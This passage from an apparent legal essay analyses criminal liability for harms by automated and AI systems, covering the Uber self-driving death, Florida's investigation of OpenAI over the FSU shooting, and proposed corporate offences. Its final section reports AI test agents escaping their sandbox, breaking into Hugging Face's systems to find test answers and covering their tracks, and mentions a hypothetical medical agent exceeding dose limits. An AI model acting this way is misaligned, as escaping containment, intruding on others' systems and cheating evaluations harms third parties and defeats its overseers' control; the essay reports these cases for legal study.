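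Uber's head of operations would probably qualify too. A prosecutor could have blamed Uber's executives directly for sending out a car that did not account for people crossing the road, with Volvo's emergency braking off and nobody to check on the single operator. Or the prosecutor could have argued that they recklessly tolerated inattentive operators, since they knew that Uber had caught 18 people using phones and still rarely looked for more. According to Gizmodo, an email obtained by the news site The Information suggested that executives had also ignored detailed warnings from Uber's safety staff. If prosecutors could have proved that, it might have been their strongest evidence.

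Polk's decision still has a reasonable defence. Uber had banned phones, trained Vasquez for three weeks and dismissed half of the operators it caught using them. It could argue that it did not tolerate phone use, and that Vasquez was hardly acting on its behalf by watching television at work. Uber also had a technical reason for switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. A jury might well have blamed Vasquez for breaking the rule rather than Uber.

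It would also have been hard to show how far Uber fell below a proper standard, because few standards existed. The federal government had no safety rules for automated driving systems, and Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission before testing them. Law & Crime reported after the crash that the governor's staff thought Uber could be criminally liable under new state rules, which counted companies as persons. But only companies testing cars with nobody inside had to confirm that they complied with those rules.

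Uber's record before the crash did not clearly show that a death was likely. Its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. It is also not obvious which executive was grossly negligent, and Arizona's statute does not mention combining the faults of several people. The legal scholar Morgan, in *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*, thinks it unlikely that anyone at Uber except the driver committed a crime.

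These are good reasons to doubt that a jury would have convicted Uber, but they do not show that there was "no basis" for charging it. Uber chose to remove the second operator, leave Volvo's automatic braking off and check the cameras only rarely. Each decision made it more likely that an ordinary lapse of attention would kill someone. Under the statute and the *Far West* case, prosecutors could have put those decisions before a jury. Polk may have thought the evidence too weak, but without her reasons nobody can tell whether she applied the right rule.

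### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez may have been what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can play a similar part when the system fails. The operator takes the blame despite having had limited control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Flight 447 was one of her examples.

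The idea fits Uber's arrangements well. The company had a machine do most of the driving, kept a person on hand for rare emergencies, and designed the system to give no alert during the first second of an emergency. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anybody can reasonably be expected to respond instantly then. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the crash, so someone who waited for it could not have saved Herzberg.

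But Vasquez had been trained to watch for pedestrians and was supposed to do so without waiting for an alert. She had a clear view of Herzberg but was looking at something else. Flight 447's pilots had a much better excuse, because nobody had prepared them for the failure they faced. The psychology of complacency explains why an operator's mind wanders, and it may justify a lighter sentence, but it is a weaker excuse for an operator who starts a television show before the car leaves the depot.

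In criminal law, one party's guilt also does not by itself reduce another's, so Vasquez would still have been guilty if Uber had been convicted too. If the result was unfair, it was mainly because no court ever judged the company.

### Negligence failures

Some criminal lawyers describe a different problem, which they call a *negligence failure*, in which an AI system causes harm but nobody is negligent under the usual tests because no human foresaw the harm or reasonably could have. For example, an automated car might kill a family after a reflection from a rooftop briefly disrupts its sensing. The car's owner knew only that something might go wrong, as with any machine, whereas a person who drives with faulty brakes knows what is likely to happen.

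Several features of modern AI make such cases more likely. A system that learns from data doesn't follow a list of rules that its designers could check in advance, and even the designers may be unable to explain its decisions. Many people work on it, so a fatal error may come from several small mistakes that no one could have connected. The person meant to supervise it may have too little time to regain control. Owners may even have a reason to learn as little as possible about how their cars work, because ignorance makes it easier to deny that they foresaw a danger.

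Herzberg's death was foreseeable in the sense that negligence requires, even though nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of classifications. A pedestrian crossing a city street was an ordinary danger, and Uber trained its operators to expect it. Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone foresaw the software's precise mistake, but they did have to show that someone should have foreseen that the software would sometimes fail to recognize a pedestrian and that a lone, bored operator might not notice her either.

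Cases that negligence law truly cannot reach are probably rarer than the theory suggests, especially for companies. A company can limit what a system does without predicting its every error, and Britain's 2007 corporate manslaughter offence may require it to. Such cases remain possible where a developer has tested carefully and built in good safeguards. If nobody was at fault, the lack of a conviction is the correct result, and the victim's family needs compensation more than a prosecution.

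### Kevin Aziz Riad and Tesla's Autopilot

Drivers who aren't testing a car for an employer can also be charged. In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a motorway near Los Angeles with its Autopilot system on, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged him with vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. NHPR reports that this was believed to be the first felony case against a driver using a partly automated system. He pleaded no contest, and in June 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

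Autopilot is legally simpler than Uber's test system. It steers and controls the car's speed, but the person in the driver's seat remains the driver and must watch the road at all times, so a prosecutor can treat a crash like any other case of careless driving. As with Uber's system, though, that person may stop watching. The NTSB had already blamed driver inattention and overreliance on automation for crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018, and had asked manufacturers for better ways to detect when drivers stop paying attention.

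Prosecutors have continued to focus on drivers. In 2024 Pennsylvania charged the driver of a Ford with homicide while under the influence of alcohol, after the car, running Ford's BlueCruise system, killed two men on a Philadelphia motorway. Drink-driving and speeding are familiar kinds of fault that a jury can understand without evidence about software. To convict the manufacturer, prosecutors would have to prove that its design was criminally negligent even though the driver had agreed to stay alert.

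### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 followed a four-year review by the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart. Under the Act, regulators will authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road. While such a car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat counts as a "user-in-charge" instead of a driver, and cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as dangerous driving or speeding.

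The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and ready to take over when the car signals. The Law Commission compared this with a fire alarm, which people can respond to without having watched it. The car must give a clear warning and enough time to understand the situation. If the user has not taken over in that time, they lose the immunity and legally become the driver again. If the warning is too short, a user who has been reading may be unable to work out what is happening, and could become a moral crumple zone again.

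Responsibility for how the car drives passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer. This company must keep the car safe and legal throughout its use. If the company fails to do so, regulators can fine it, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. A licensed operator, which can be the same company, must oversee each journey by a car that needs nobody in the driver's seat, such as a driverless taxi.

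Most of these penalties are regulatory, so the Act moves much of the blame out of criminal law. The main criminal offences a company can commit under it are giving regulators false or misleading information about safety and withholding information it should have given them. Either offence is more serious if it leads to a death or serious injury, and senior managers can also be guilty if they consented to the offence or connived at it.

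This approach avoids some of the difficulties in the Uber case, because prosecutors could compare what the company knew with what it told the regulator instead of tracing a fatal decision through thousands of lines of code and dozens of engineers. But a careless company that told the regulator everything would not commit this offence. If a death followed, prosecutors would have to turn to corporate manslaughter or health and safety law.

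The Act would not have protected Vasquez. Uber's car was unfinished and needed constant watching, so it could not have qualified as self-driving, and the safety driver of a test car still counts as a driver. A duty to give regulators safety information might have helped Herzberg more. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to explain, before testing, how they would deal with inattentive operators, which Uber would have struggled to do.

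In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilot schemes for driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, users-in-charge still could not rely on the immunity in December 2026.

### France's ordinance of 2021

France had already changed its road code through an ordinance of April 2021, in force since September 2022. Drivers there are not criminally liable for offences that an automated system causes while it controls the car, provided they switched it on in line with its conditions of use and are able to take over on request. When the system can no longer handle the driving, it must alert the driver, ask them to take over and, if they do not, bring the car to the safest state it can. Uber's system also alerted its operator and slowed the car when it was about to leave its mapped route, but it did not warn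 Vasquez when it first detected that the car was about to hit Herzberg.

Under French law, the manufacturer can be held criminally responsible for unintentional deaths and injuries that occur while the system is in control. Prosecutors must still prove fault, but ordinary negligence is enough, as it was in the case against Airbus. A French manufacturer therefore faces a more direct risk of a homicide conviction than a British one.

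French drivers are less well protected than British ones will be. They must respond to some events, such as an approaching emergency vehicle, even without a prompt from the car. They can also lose their immunity by ignoring the conditions of use. The Law Commission thought it unrealistic to expect drivers to check long lists of conditions before every journey, and preferred to require cars that cannot drive themselves where it would be unsafe. That puts the duty on the company that can write the software, which seems better.

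### The overnight dose and the technician

In the invented hospital case, the technician is most like Vasquez, as the junior person whose mistake is easiest to see. An Arizona prosecutor might charge the technician alone with negligent homicide, because switching off a drug alarm is a deliberate act that a jury can easily understand. But the technician has a better defence than Vasquez, because the alarm kept sounding for no reason and nobody had told the technician to watch the agent, whereas Vasquez's whole job was to watch the road. The hospital's operations director removed the human check, much as Uber removed the second operator. Under Arizona's rule, the director's authorisation of that change could make the hospital guilty if the change was a gross deviation from reasonable care. But the director could hardly have recklessly tolerated the switched-off alarm without knowing about it.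 The British and French driving laws give the technician no immunity, because they apply only to vehicles. A similar law for medical agents would probably not help either, because it would protect people from blame for what the agent did, and the case against the technician rests on disabling a separate safeguard.

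## Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

On 21 April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, over a mass shooting that killed two people at Florida State University (FSU). Prosecutors blame a human gunman for the deaths, unlike in the Uber case, where nobody meant the test car to kill Elaine Herzberg. They are considering whether OpenAI is guilty too, because ChatGPT answered the gunman's questions. Uthmeier's theory treats those answers as the help of an accomplice. An accomplice shares the guilt for a crime by helping or encouraging the person who commits it, but must also intend the crime to happen. Prosecutors have not publicly named anyone at OpenAI who intended the shooting.

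### The shooting and the chat logs

On 17 April 2025 a gunman opened fire near the student union on FSU's Tallahassee campus, killing two men who worked there. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* counts five people injured, while Schneider (2026), in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*, counts six. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, an FSU student, with two counts of first-degree murder and several counts of attempted murder, and said they would seek the death penalty. Investigators say he used his stepmother's former service weapon. As of April 2026, his trial was scheduled to begin on 19 October, and court filings listed more than 200 AI messages as evidence.

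Uthmeier says the logs show ChatGPT advising Ikner on which gun and ammunition to use, whether the gun would be useful at short range, and when and where on campus he would meet the most people, according to FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. Ikner also asked how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to get media attention, as Perry (2026) reports in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*.

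The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) that began a civil suit against OpenAI quotes some of the answers, mostly from an earlier lawsuit by a victim's widow. ChatGPT told Ikner that a shooting with fewer victims could still get national coverage if, for example, it happened at a major college. Less than a day before the attack, he asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at FSU. Minutes before it, ChatGPT explained how to operate a Glock handgun.

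Not every extract supports Uthmeier's summary. Asked when the student union was busiest, ChatGPT picked out Friday evenings, but the shooting was on a Thursday. That answer does not show that ChatGPT helped to choose the time, though other messages may. A jury would need to see the whole conversation, because whether a question about crowds looks innocent depends on what came before it.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Kate Waters, replied that "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime". She said the chatbot had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". OpenAI also says it contacted the police after the shooting to share information about the account.

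### What prosecutors asked for

The state's Office of Statewide Prosecution, which works under Uthmeier, sent OpenAI subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) lists what they covered:

- all policies and internal training materials, from 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026, on users who threaten to harm themselves or others
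- all policies and training materials from the same period on cooperating with the police, including when to report a past, present or possible future crime
- organisation charts showing executives, directors, department heads and senior managers on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting, and a list of all employees working on ChatGPT on those dates
- OpenAI's public statements about the shooting.

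The charts and staff lists would help prosecutors identify the people whose guilt could make OpenAI criminally liable. The policies would show what staff were supposed to do about a dangerous user. The list of requests does not mention design documents or safety tests, which prosecutors would need to prove that OpenAI had built ChatGPT carelessly. Uthmeier has said he wants to know "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", so later requests may have gone further.

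Florida's attorney general has since expanded the investigation to cover the killing of two University of South Florida doctoral students in 2026, because the suspect allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body. On 8 September he said the criminal investigation was continuing and that he expected to issue more subpoenas within about a week, according to FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026). By early December 2026, prosecutors had announced no charges against OpenAI or anyone who works there.

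### The civil suit

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. The state alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while knowing it was dangerous. Its claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, defective design and public nuisance. OpenAI responded that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved in two shootings to seek real-world support, according to KAFE's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*.

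Florida and OpenAI spent the summer disputing which court should hear the suit. OpenAI moved it to federal court because the state's claims rely partly on a federal children's privacy law, as WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) explains. The federal judge decided that the court had no jurisdiction and sent the case back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

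On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) reports that he wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adopts more safety measures. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the request as under deliberation. Florida would not have to prove a crime to get the order, which could cost OpenAI far more than PG&E's fine over the Camp Fire.

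### Whether ChatGPT's answers count as help

Under Florida's law on principals, a person who aids, abets or counsels someone in committing a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it, if the crime is committed or attempted. Uthmeier said his prosecutors had told him that "if it was a person on the other end of that screen", they would charge that person with murder.

OpenAI's point that the information was public is a weak answer to the claim that ChatGPT helped, because an accomplice's help does not have to be essential. Someone who knowingly drives a killer to the victim's house is an accomplice even if the killer could have taken a bus. Similarly, an explanation of how a gun works minutes before a shooting could help the gunman even if he could have found the same facts elsewhere.

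The public source of the information matters more to intent, because people who repeat widely known facts usually have an innocent reason. It is harder to assume one when someone supplies a secret, such as the code to a locked building.

### Whose intent it would be

Under Florida's standard jury instructions, a helper is guilty only if they consciously intended the crime to be committed and did or said something meant to help. Uthmeier assumes this intent when he makes his comparison with a person. Someone who gave Ikner the same answers would be guilty of murder if they had worked out what he was planning and answered in order to help him, but a librarian who suspected nothing would not be guilty of any crime.

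If a person had typed ChatGPT's answers, a jury might well infer that intent from the conversation, because someone who discusses how many victims attract attention, then guns, then crowds, has had plenty of warning. But no human gave the answers, and ChatGPT is not a person in law, so the law would not recognise a guilty mind behind them even if they looked purposeful.

Prosecutors would therefore have to look for intent among OpenAI's staff. The engineers who trained ChatGPT knew that it would answer questions about guns and university campuses, but they had no reason to know that Ikner would ask them. OpenAI's executives may have known that a few of its hundreds of millions of users would be planning violence, but knowing this is not the same as intending that anyone be shot. If that knowledge were enough, a company that publishes street maps would be an accomplice to burglaries planned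 with them.

Uthmeier's description of the people he is looking for does not fit the murder theory. He wants to hold individuals accountable if they "knew that this type of dangerous behavior might take place" and carried on for profit. Ignoring a known risk is recklessness, which is not enough to make a person an accomplice to premeditated murder.

The case would be stronger if an employee had read Ikner's messages before the shooting, but prosecutors have not said that anyone did. A victim's family is suing over a different shooting, in 2026 at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI staff reportedly considered alerting the police about the alleged gunman in that case, but the company decided not to. Even an employee who made that decision would probably have misjudged the danger rather than wanted people to die.

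### A company with no guilty employee

Uthmeier is right that there is "nothing new about corporations being held liable for criminal conduct". In 1999, Florida prosecutors charged SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance firm, with murder and manslaughter over a ValuJet crash that had killed 110 people, though they later dropped those charges in a plea deal. But SabreTech's workers had mishandled the oxygen canisters that fed the fire on board, so prosecutors could identify what particular employees had done wrong.

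Respondeat superior attributes an employee's crime to the company, so OpenAI isn't liable under it if no employee committed a crime. A prosecutor might try to treat ChatGPT as the employee, so that giving the answers became OpenAI's own act. That could establish the conduct, but the prosecutor would still have to prove a guilty mind, and courts apply the doctrine to people, not software. Diamantis's proposal to treat an algorithm's acts as a company's own would change this, but no legislature has adopted it.

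Collective knowledge would not establish intent either. It might show that OpenAI knew both that ChatGPT gave advice about weapons and that some users were violent, but murder requires more than knowledge of a general danger.

### Manslaughter by culpable negligence

Manslaughter would suit the evidence better. Florida law treats a killing through "culpable negligence", meaning conduct that shows reckless disregard for human life, as manslaughter even if nobody intended the death. OpenAI's policies on users who make threats, which prosecutors asked for first, would be much better evidence of carelessness than of an intention to kill.

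The state has already made a similar accusation in its civil suit. It alleges that OpenAI ignored precautions recommended by its own scientists, that Altman personally pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review, and that this showed conscious disregard for people's lives. To use these allegations in a criminal trial, prosecutors would have to prove them beyond reasonable doubt and show that they concerned the version of ChatGPT Ikner used.

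In a federal suit over the shooting, OpenAI has already set out part of its likely defence. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The argument about knowledge is persuasive if the jury must consider Ikner in particular, but less so if it can consider users in general. Just as Uber could foresee that its software would sometimes miss a pedestrian, OpenAI could foresee that some users would ask for help with violence. But nearly every question about guns comes from someone who will never shoot anybody, so a prosecutor would have to show that a careful company would have recognised this conversation as different. The best evidence that it was different is the questions about the number of victims and the punishment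 for school shooters.

OpenAI's argument about warnings depends on what prosecutors accuse it of. Uthmeier has complained that the conversation should have raised a red flag with the police. He is accusing OpenAI of an omission, and American law seldom requires anyone to report a stranger's plans. Prosecutors could avoid this problem by focusing on the answers, because giving an answer is an act.

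To convict OpenAI of manslaughter through its own negligence, prosecutors would also normally have to prove that the two men would not have died without that negligence. That could be difficult, because the man they accuse had access to a gun and, on their account, had decided to use it. He might have gone ahead even if ChatGPT had refused to answer any of his questions. The murder theory avoids this difficulty because an accomplice can be guilty even if the killer would have succeeded without help.

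His decision might also break the causal link, even if the answers did make a difference. Another person's intentional crime usually breaks it, as the drug user's free choice did in *Kennedy*. American courts sometimes make an exception when the crime was exactly the danger the defendant should have guarded against. Prosecutors would have to argue that violence by users is such a danger for a chatbot company. That argument is plausible, but accepting it would greatly extend the scope of manslaughter, and a court might prefer to leave that change to the legislature.

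### Free speech

A prosecution based on words also has to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects most speech from punishment, including much speech about weapons and violence. It does not protect someone who deliberately helps with a particular crime by giving instructions.

In the closest precedent, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a contract-killing manual that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended the book to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession and can point to the safeguards it has built. The First Amendment would therefore make intent more important in a murder case. It could be an even greater obstacle to a manslaughter charge, which would punish OpenAI for speech that nobody there meant to be harmful.

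OpenAI would first have to show that a chatbot's output counts as speech under the First Amendment. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that another company's chatbot output was speech, though the ruling came early in the case, a suit over a teenager's suicide. If courts eventually treat chatbots as ordinary products, a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI sold a dangerous product, and the First Amendment would matter much less.

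### The proposed Florida law

On 8 September 2026 Uthmeier proposed legislation under which prosecutors would not need to find a guilty employee. "A chatbot cannot be charged", he said, but the corporation that designed and trained it can. A company would be criminally liable if it owned, controlled or distributed an AI system that participated in a crime. According to State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable*, liable companies would include any with practical control over the system's design, training, development or safety settings.

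A convicted company could have to pay fines and compensate victims. A court could also appoint a monitor to supervise it, as one did with PG&E, or suspend its business in Florida. For a large AI company, suspension would probably be the most serious of these penalties.

Uthmeier's office did not say what knowledge, intent or involvement its proposal would require prosecutors to prove against the company, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). If they had to prove none of these, a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and blocked thousands of dangerous requests would be guilty when one got through. English judges limited corporate guilt to wrongdoing by senior people partly to avoid convicting careful companies. If prosecutors had to prove intent, the proposal would add little to the existing law on principals.

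A better option would be a defence for companies that can prove they took reasonable precautions, like the one in Britain's offence of failure to prevent fraud. It would give developers a reason to improve their safeguards, and a trial could focus on what the company had done to prevent such crimes.

The law would also have to define when a chatbot participates in a crime. A chatbot plainly participates if it writes a threatening letter at a user's request, but it is less clear that it does if it tells a future burglar a building's opening hours. The word "distributed" is also a problem because it could cover a business that only resells access to a model and cannot change how the model behaves.

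Uthmeier had not yet drafted the legislation when he announced it. Lawmakers will not consider it before their regular session in March 2027 unless someone calls a special session, according to *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* (2026). The legislation may struggle to pass. In 2026 the Florida House rejected an AI consumer protection bill that the Senate had approved, and its speaker said he preferred to leave AI regulation to the federal government, as Central Florida Public Media's *Uthmeier Expands OpenAI Probe Over FSU Shooting, Now Criminal* (2026) reports. Even if the legislation passes, Florida could not apply the new offence to the FSU shooting, because the US Constitution bars states from punishing people under criminal laws passed after the act.

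### How this differs from an agent that kills

Accomplice liability requires somebody else to have committed a crime. In the FSU case, prosecutors say a human decided to kill, and OpenAI's guilt would depend on its part in his crime. When an AI agent causes a death that nobody wanted, the developer has no murderer to be an accomplice to, because the agent cannot commit murder and no human did. Prosecutors therefore could not use Uthmeier's theory, even if the developer had been extremely careless.

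Causation is the other main difference. ChatGPT gave Ikner information, but a person still had to fire the gun. An agent that administers a drug or steers a car causes the harm directly, so its developer cannot argue that the death resulted from someone else's free choice to kill. Causation would therefore be easier to prove in a manslaughter case over an agent's mistake than in one over the FSU shooting, although the agent's mistake may seem much less wicked.

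Some cases will fall in between. OpenAI's newer models can operate a computer as well as answer questions, so a user planning an attack might ask one to order equipment or book transport. That help would be much harder to describe as public information. But the user would still have chosen to kill, and prosecutors would still need to show that someone at the developer meant to help.

### The overnight dose and accomplice liability

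Uthmeier's theory would not apply to either company in the invented hospital case, because nobody decided to kill the patient and there was no murder for the agent to assist. If the agent were a person, a prosecutor might charge it with manslaughter for knowingly exceeding dose limits to meet discharge targets, but the developer would not be guilty unless its own people were also at fault. The theory would become relevant if a member of the hospital's staff had wanted the patient dead and asked the agent for a lethal dose. That person would be guilty of murder, and the developer, much like OpenAI, would be guilty as an accomplice only if someone who worked there had meant to help with such a killing. The engineer's log would not prove that intent, but it would be useful evidence for a manslaughter charge based on culpable negligence. Uthmeier's proposed law could cover the developer, and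 perhaps the hospital if it controlled the agent's safety settings. But on the original facts it is unclear whether the agent participated in a crime, because perhaps none of the four people committed one.

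## The 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents, and proposals for new offences

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Nobody died, but the case matters because a person who did the same thing would have committed several crimes, and here prosecutors had no evident defendant. Lawyers have proposed ways to fill this gap, some of them years before the intrusion.

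### The gap in computer crime law

Britain's main computer crime statute, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, makes it an offence to intentionally gain access to a computer, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers someone who knowingly does an unauthorised act to a computer and is reckless about whether this will impair it. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) points out that doing an act includes "causing an act to be done", which might cover a person who acts through an agent. But recklessness is enough only for the impairment, and the defendant must still have known about the unauthorised act. OpenAI says it learned of the intrusion only after Hugging Face announced it.

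American law has a similar problem. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that the federal computer fraud statute would probably prohibit what the agents did if a human had done it, but no human directed them. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

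Some scholars doubt that the gap is real. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that courts have always inferred intent and attributed it to others in order to allocate blame, rather than simply reporting what was in someone's mind. It concludes that existing rules on agency and companies can already assign an AI system's conduct to the people behind it. This argument is more convincing for contracts and compensation than for crime, because even respondeat superior requires a guilty employee, and OpenAI seems to have had none.

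### If the target had been a hospital

Darryl Slabe, a former Australian lawyer and policy adviser, warns in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026) that someone could point the same kind of agent at a hospital network. If OpenAI's agents had instead broken into a hospital, disabled a system that its staff relied on, and caused a patient's death, the gap in computer crime law would have mattered less, because some homicide offences require only negligence. The gap would still have ruled out unlawful act manslaughter, because that offence depends on a deliberate crime and no human had committed one.

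OpenAI had switched off some safety filters to measure its models' full abilities, and relied on the test environment to contain them. If the person who approved this were tried in England for gross negligence manslaughter, the jury would have to decide, under *Rose*, whether a serious and obvious risk of death was clear from what that person already knew. It would probably have found that no such risk was clear in July 2026, because a breakout of this kind had hardly any precedent. Mishcon de Reya expects the next company to find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the consequences. Anthropic has since disclosed three intrusions during its own tests that it had not noticed at the time, and Meta has made a similar disclosure.

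Corporate manslaughter would be a more promising charge, because a jury could judge how senior managers had organised the test without having to find that any one person foresaw the death. The prosecution would ask who had authorised the weaker safeguards, how staff had checked that the environment was sealed, and why OpenAI noticed nothing until another company raised the alarm. In France, ordinary negligence by the company's leadership could be enough, but an American prosecutor would usually have to find an employee who was criminally negligent.

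If the intrusion had killed someone, prosecutors would therefore have had possible defendants, but it would have been difficult to prove that their fault was serious enough. This makes the case for new homicide law weaker than it first appears from the Hugging Face incident. The proposals matter most where fault is spread across a company, or where prosecutors cannot find out who was at fault.

### Counting the agent's acts as the company's own

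Diamantis deals with a company's acts and its state of mind separately. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis 2021) proposes treating an algorithm's acts as those of any company that has substantial control over it and claims substantial benefits from it.

Control depends on the powers to design the algorithm, modify it, override its decisions and shut it down. No single power is decisive, but a company with more of them has more control. Indirect power also counts, such as a contractual right to make another company change the software. Several companies may satisfy the test at once.

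Diamantis requires control because the law should put pressure on whoever can prevent the harm, and benefit because it is fair for those who share a company's profits to bear its losses too. Either condition alone would cover too much. A social media company would be responsible under a test of control alone whenever a user misused its platform to hurt somebody, and a test of benefit alone would make a business that relied on a search engine responsible for harm the search engine caused.

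Diamantis applies the rule to two deaths. Uber designed, monitored and modified its self-driving car and could override it or take it off the road, so the killing of Elaine Herzberg would count as Uber's own act. In 2015, a robot crushed Wanda Holbrook at the car-parts factory where she worked. Her employer, Ventra Ionia, benefited from the robot but apparently had not designed it, and may have had no power to modify or stop it. In that case, the killing might count as the act of the manufacturer or of whichever company maintained the robot. If no company could have stopped the robot, Diamantis would fall back on the employee who authorised its use without that safeguard.

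OpenAI would probably satisfy Diamantis's test for the Hugging Face intrusion. It had built the agents and could shut them down, even though it did not know that it needed to. Diamantis asks whether the company benefits from the algorithm, not from each thing the algorithm does. OpenAI was running these agents for its own research, which would probably count as a benefit even though the break-in itself did the company no good, because an agent that steals the answers ruins the evaluation.

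### Inferring a state of mind

That establishes only the act. To establish the state of mind, Diamantis would compare the company with an imaginary one that employs people to do the algorithm's work. *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019) sets out his idea that a court should treat the two companies as having the same state of mind if they show the same pattern of behaviour. Otherwise, he argues, companies have a reason to replace employees with algorithms that nobody has tested properly. In an earlier article, *Corporate Criminal Minds*, Diamantis proposed that jurors should look at a company as a whole and infer its state of mind from its acts and the circumstances, as they already do with a human defendant.

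The intrusion shows why it matters what counts as a pattern of behaviour. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. If 700 employees had broken into another company's systems and tried to cover their tracks, a jury would conclude that their employer was behind it. But the agents ran on the same few models, so their behaviour may show only one flaw repeated hundreds of times, rather than hundreds of separate decisions to join in.

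Slabe objects that a pattern may be difficult to prove, and that investigating how a frontier AI system behaved is complicated and expensive. In a homicide case, the first death that an agent causes may not be part of any pattern, so the prosecutor would have little evidence for the inference except near misses and test results.

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) has since suggested treating an algorithm as negligent if it injures people more often than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same activity. The standard would rise as AI improved, and companies would have a reason to release only systems that make people safer overall. The test suits compensation claims better than manslaughter prosecutions. An agent might make fewer fatal mistakes than the average nurse even though its developer ignored a dangerous fault that an engineer could have fixed in an afternoon.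 The test would protect that developer, whose conduct a jury ought to condemn.

Diamantis admits that his rule on acts would be expensive to apply, and that nobody could be sure in advance how much control or benefit is "substantial". He still prefers it to a precise rule, under which companies would divide their powers over an algorithm so that no company met the definition.

Slabe objects that the rule ignores a company's precautions, since it only attributes the agent's acts to the company. *Algorithms Acting Badly* partly answers this by leaving fault to a separate test. But Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, argues that a company should be liable just as if the algorithm were a human employee. American federal courts can convict even a careful company for an employee's crime, so Slabe's objection is fair for that version of the rule.

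Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, make the more modest proposal of using an agent's observable features as evidence about the humans behind it. The goals it pursued would bear on what those people intended, its predictions on what they could foresee, and its safety design on whether they took proper care. This would help a jury without changing who can be guilty. Courts would have to treat the agent's predictions cautiously as evidence, because an agent may calculate that an action is dangerous without any human learning of it.

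### Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence

Slabe would have the law judge the company's precautions directly. Under his proposed offence, the prosecution would have to prove two things:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute. Nobody would have to prove that the system knew or intended anything.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so a company could commit the offence while testing an agent that it had never released.

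The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

His model is Britain's offence of failure to prevent fraud (section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023), which has a similar defence. An organisation commits the offence if an employee or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or certain of its clients. The offence came into force on 1 September 2025, according to Pump Court's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2025), and applies only to large organisations.

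Slabe changes this model by requiring no underlying crime, whereas section 199 requires somebody to have committed fraud. That solves the problem in the Hugging Face case, where the agents could not commit a crime and apparently no human had. It also makes the first element very broad. If an agent correctly recommends a risky operation and the patient dies during it, the agent's conduct has arguably caused a death, so liability would depend almost entirely on the defence.

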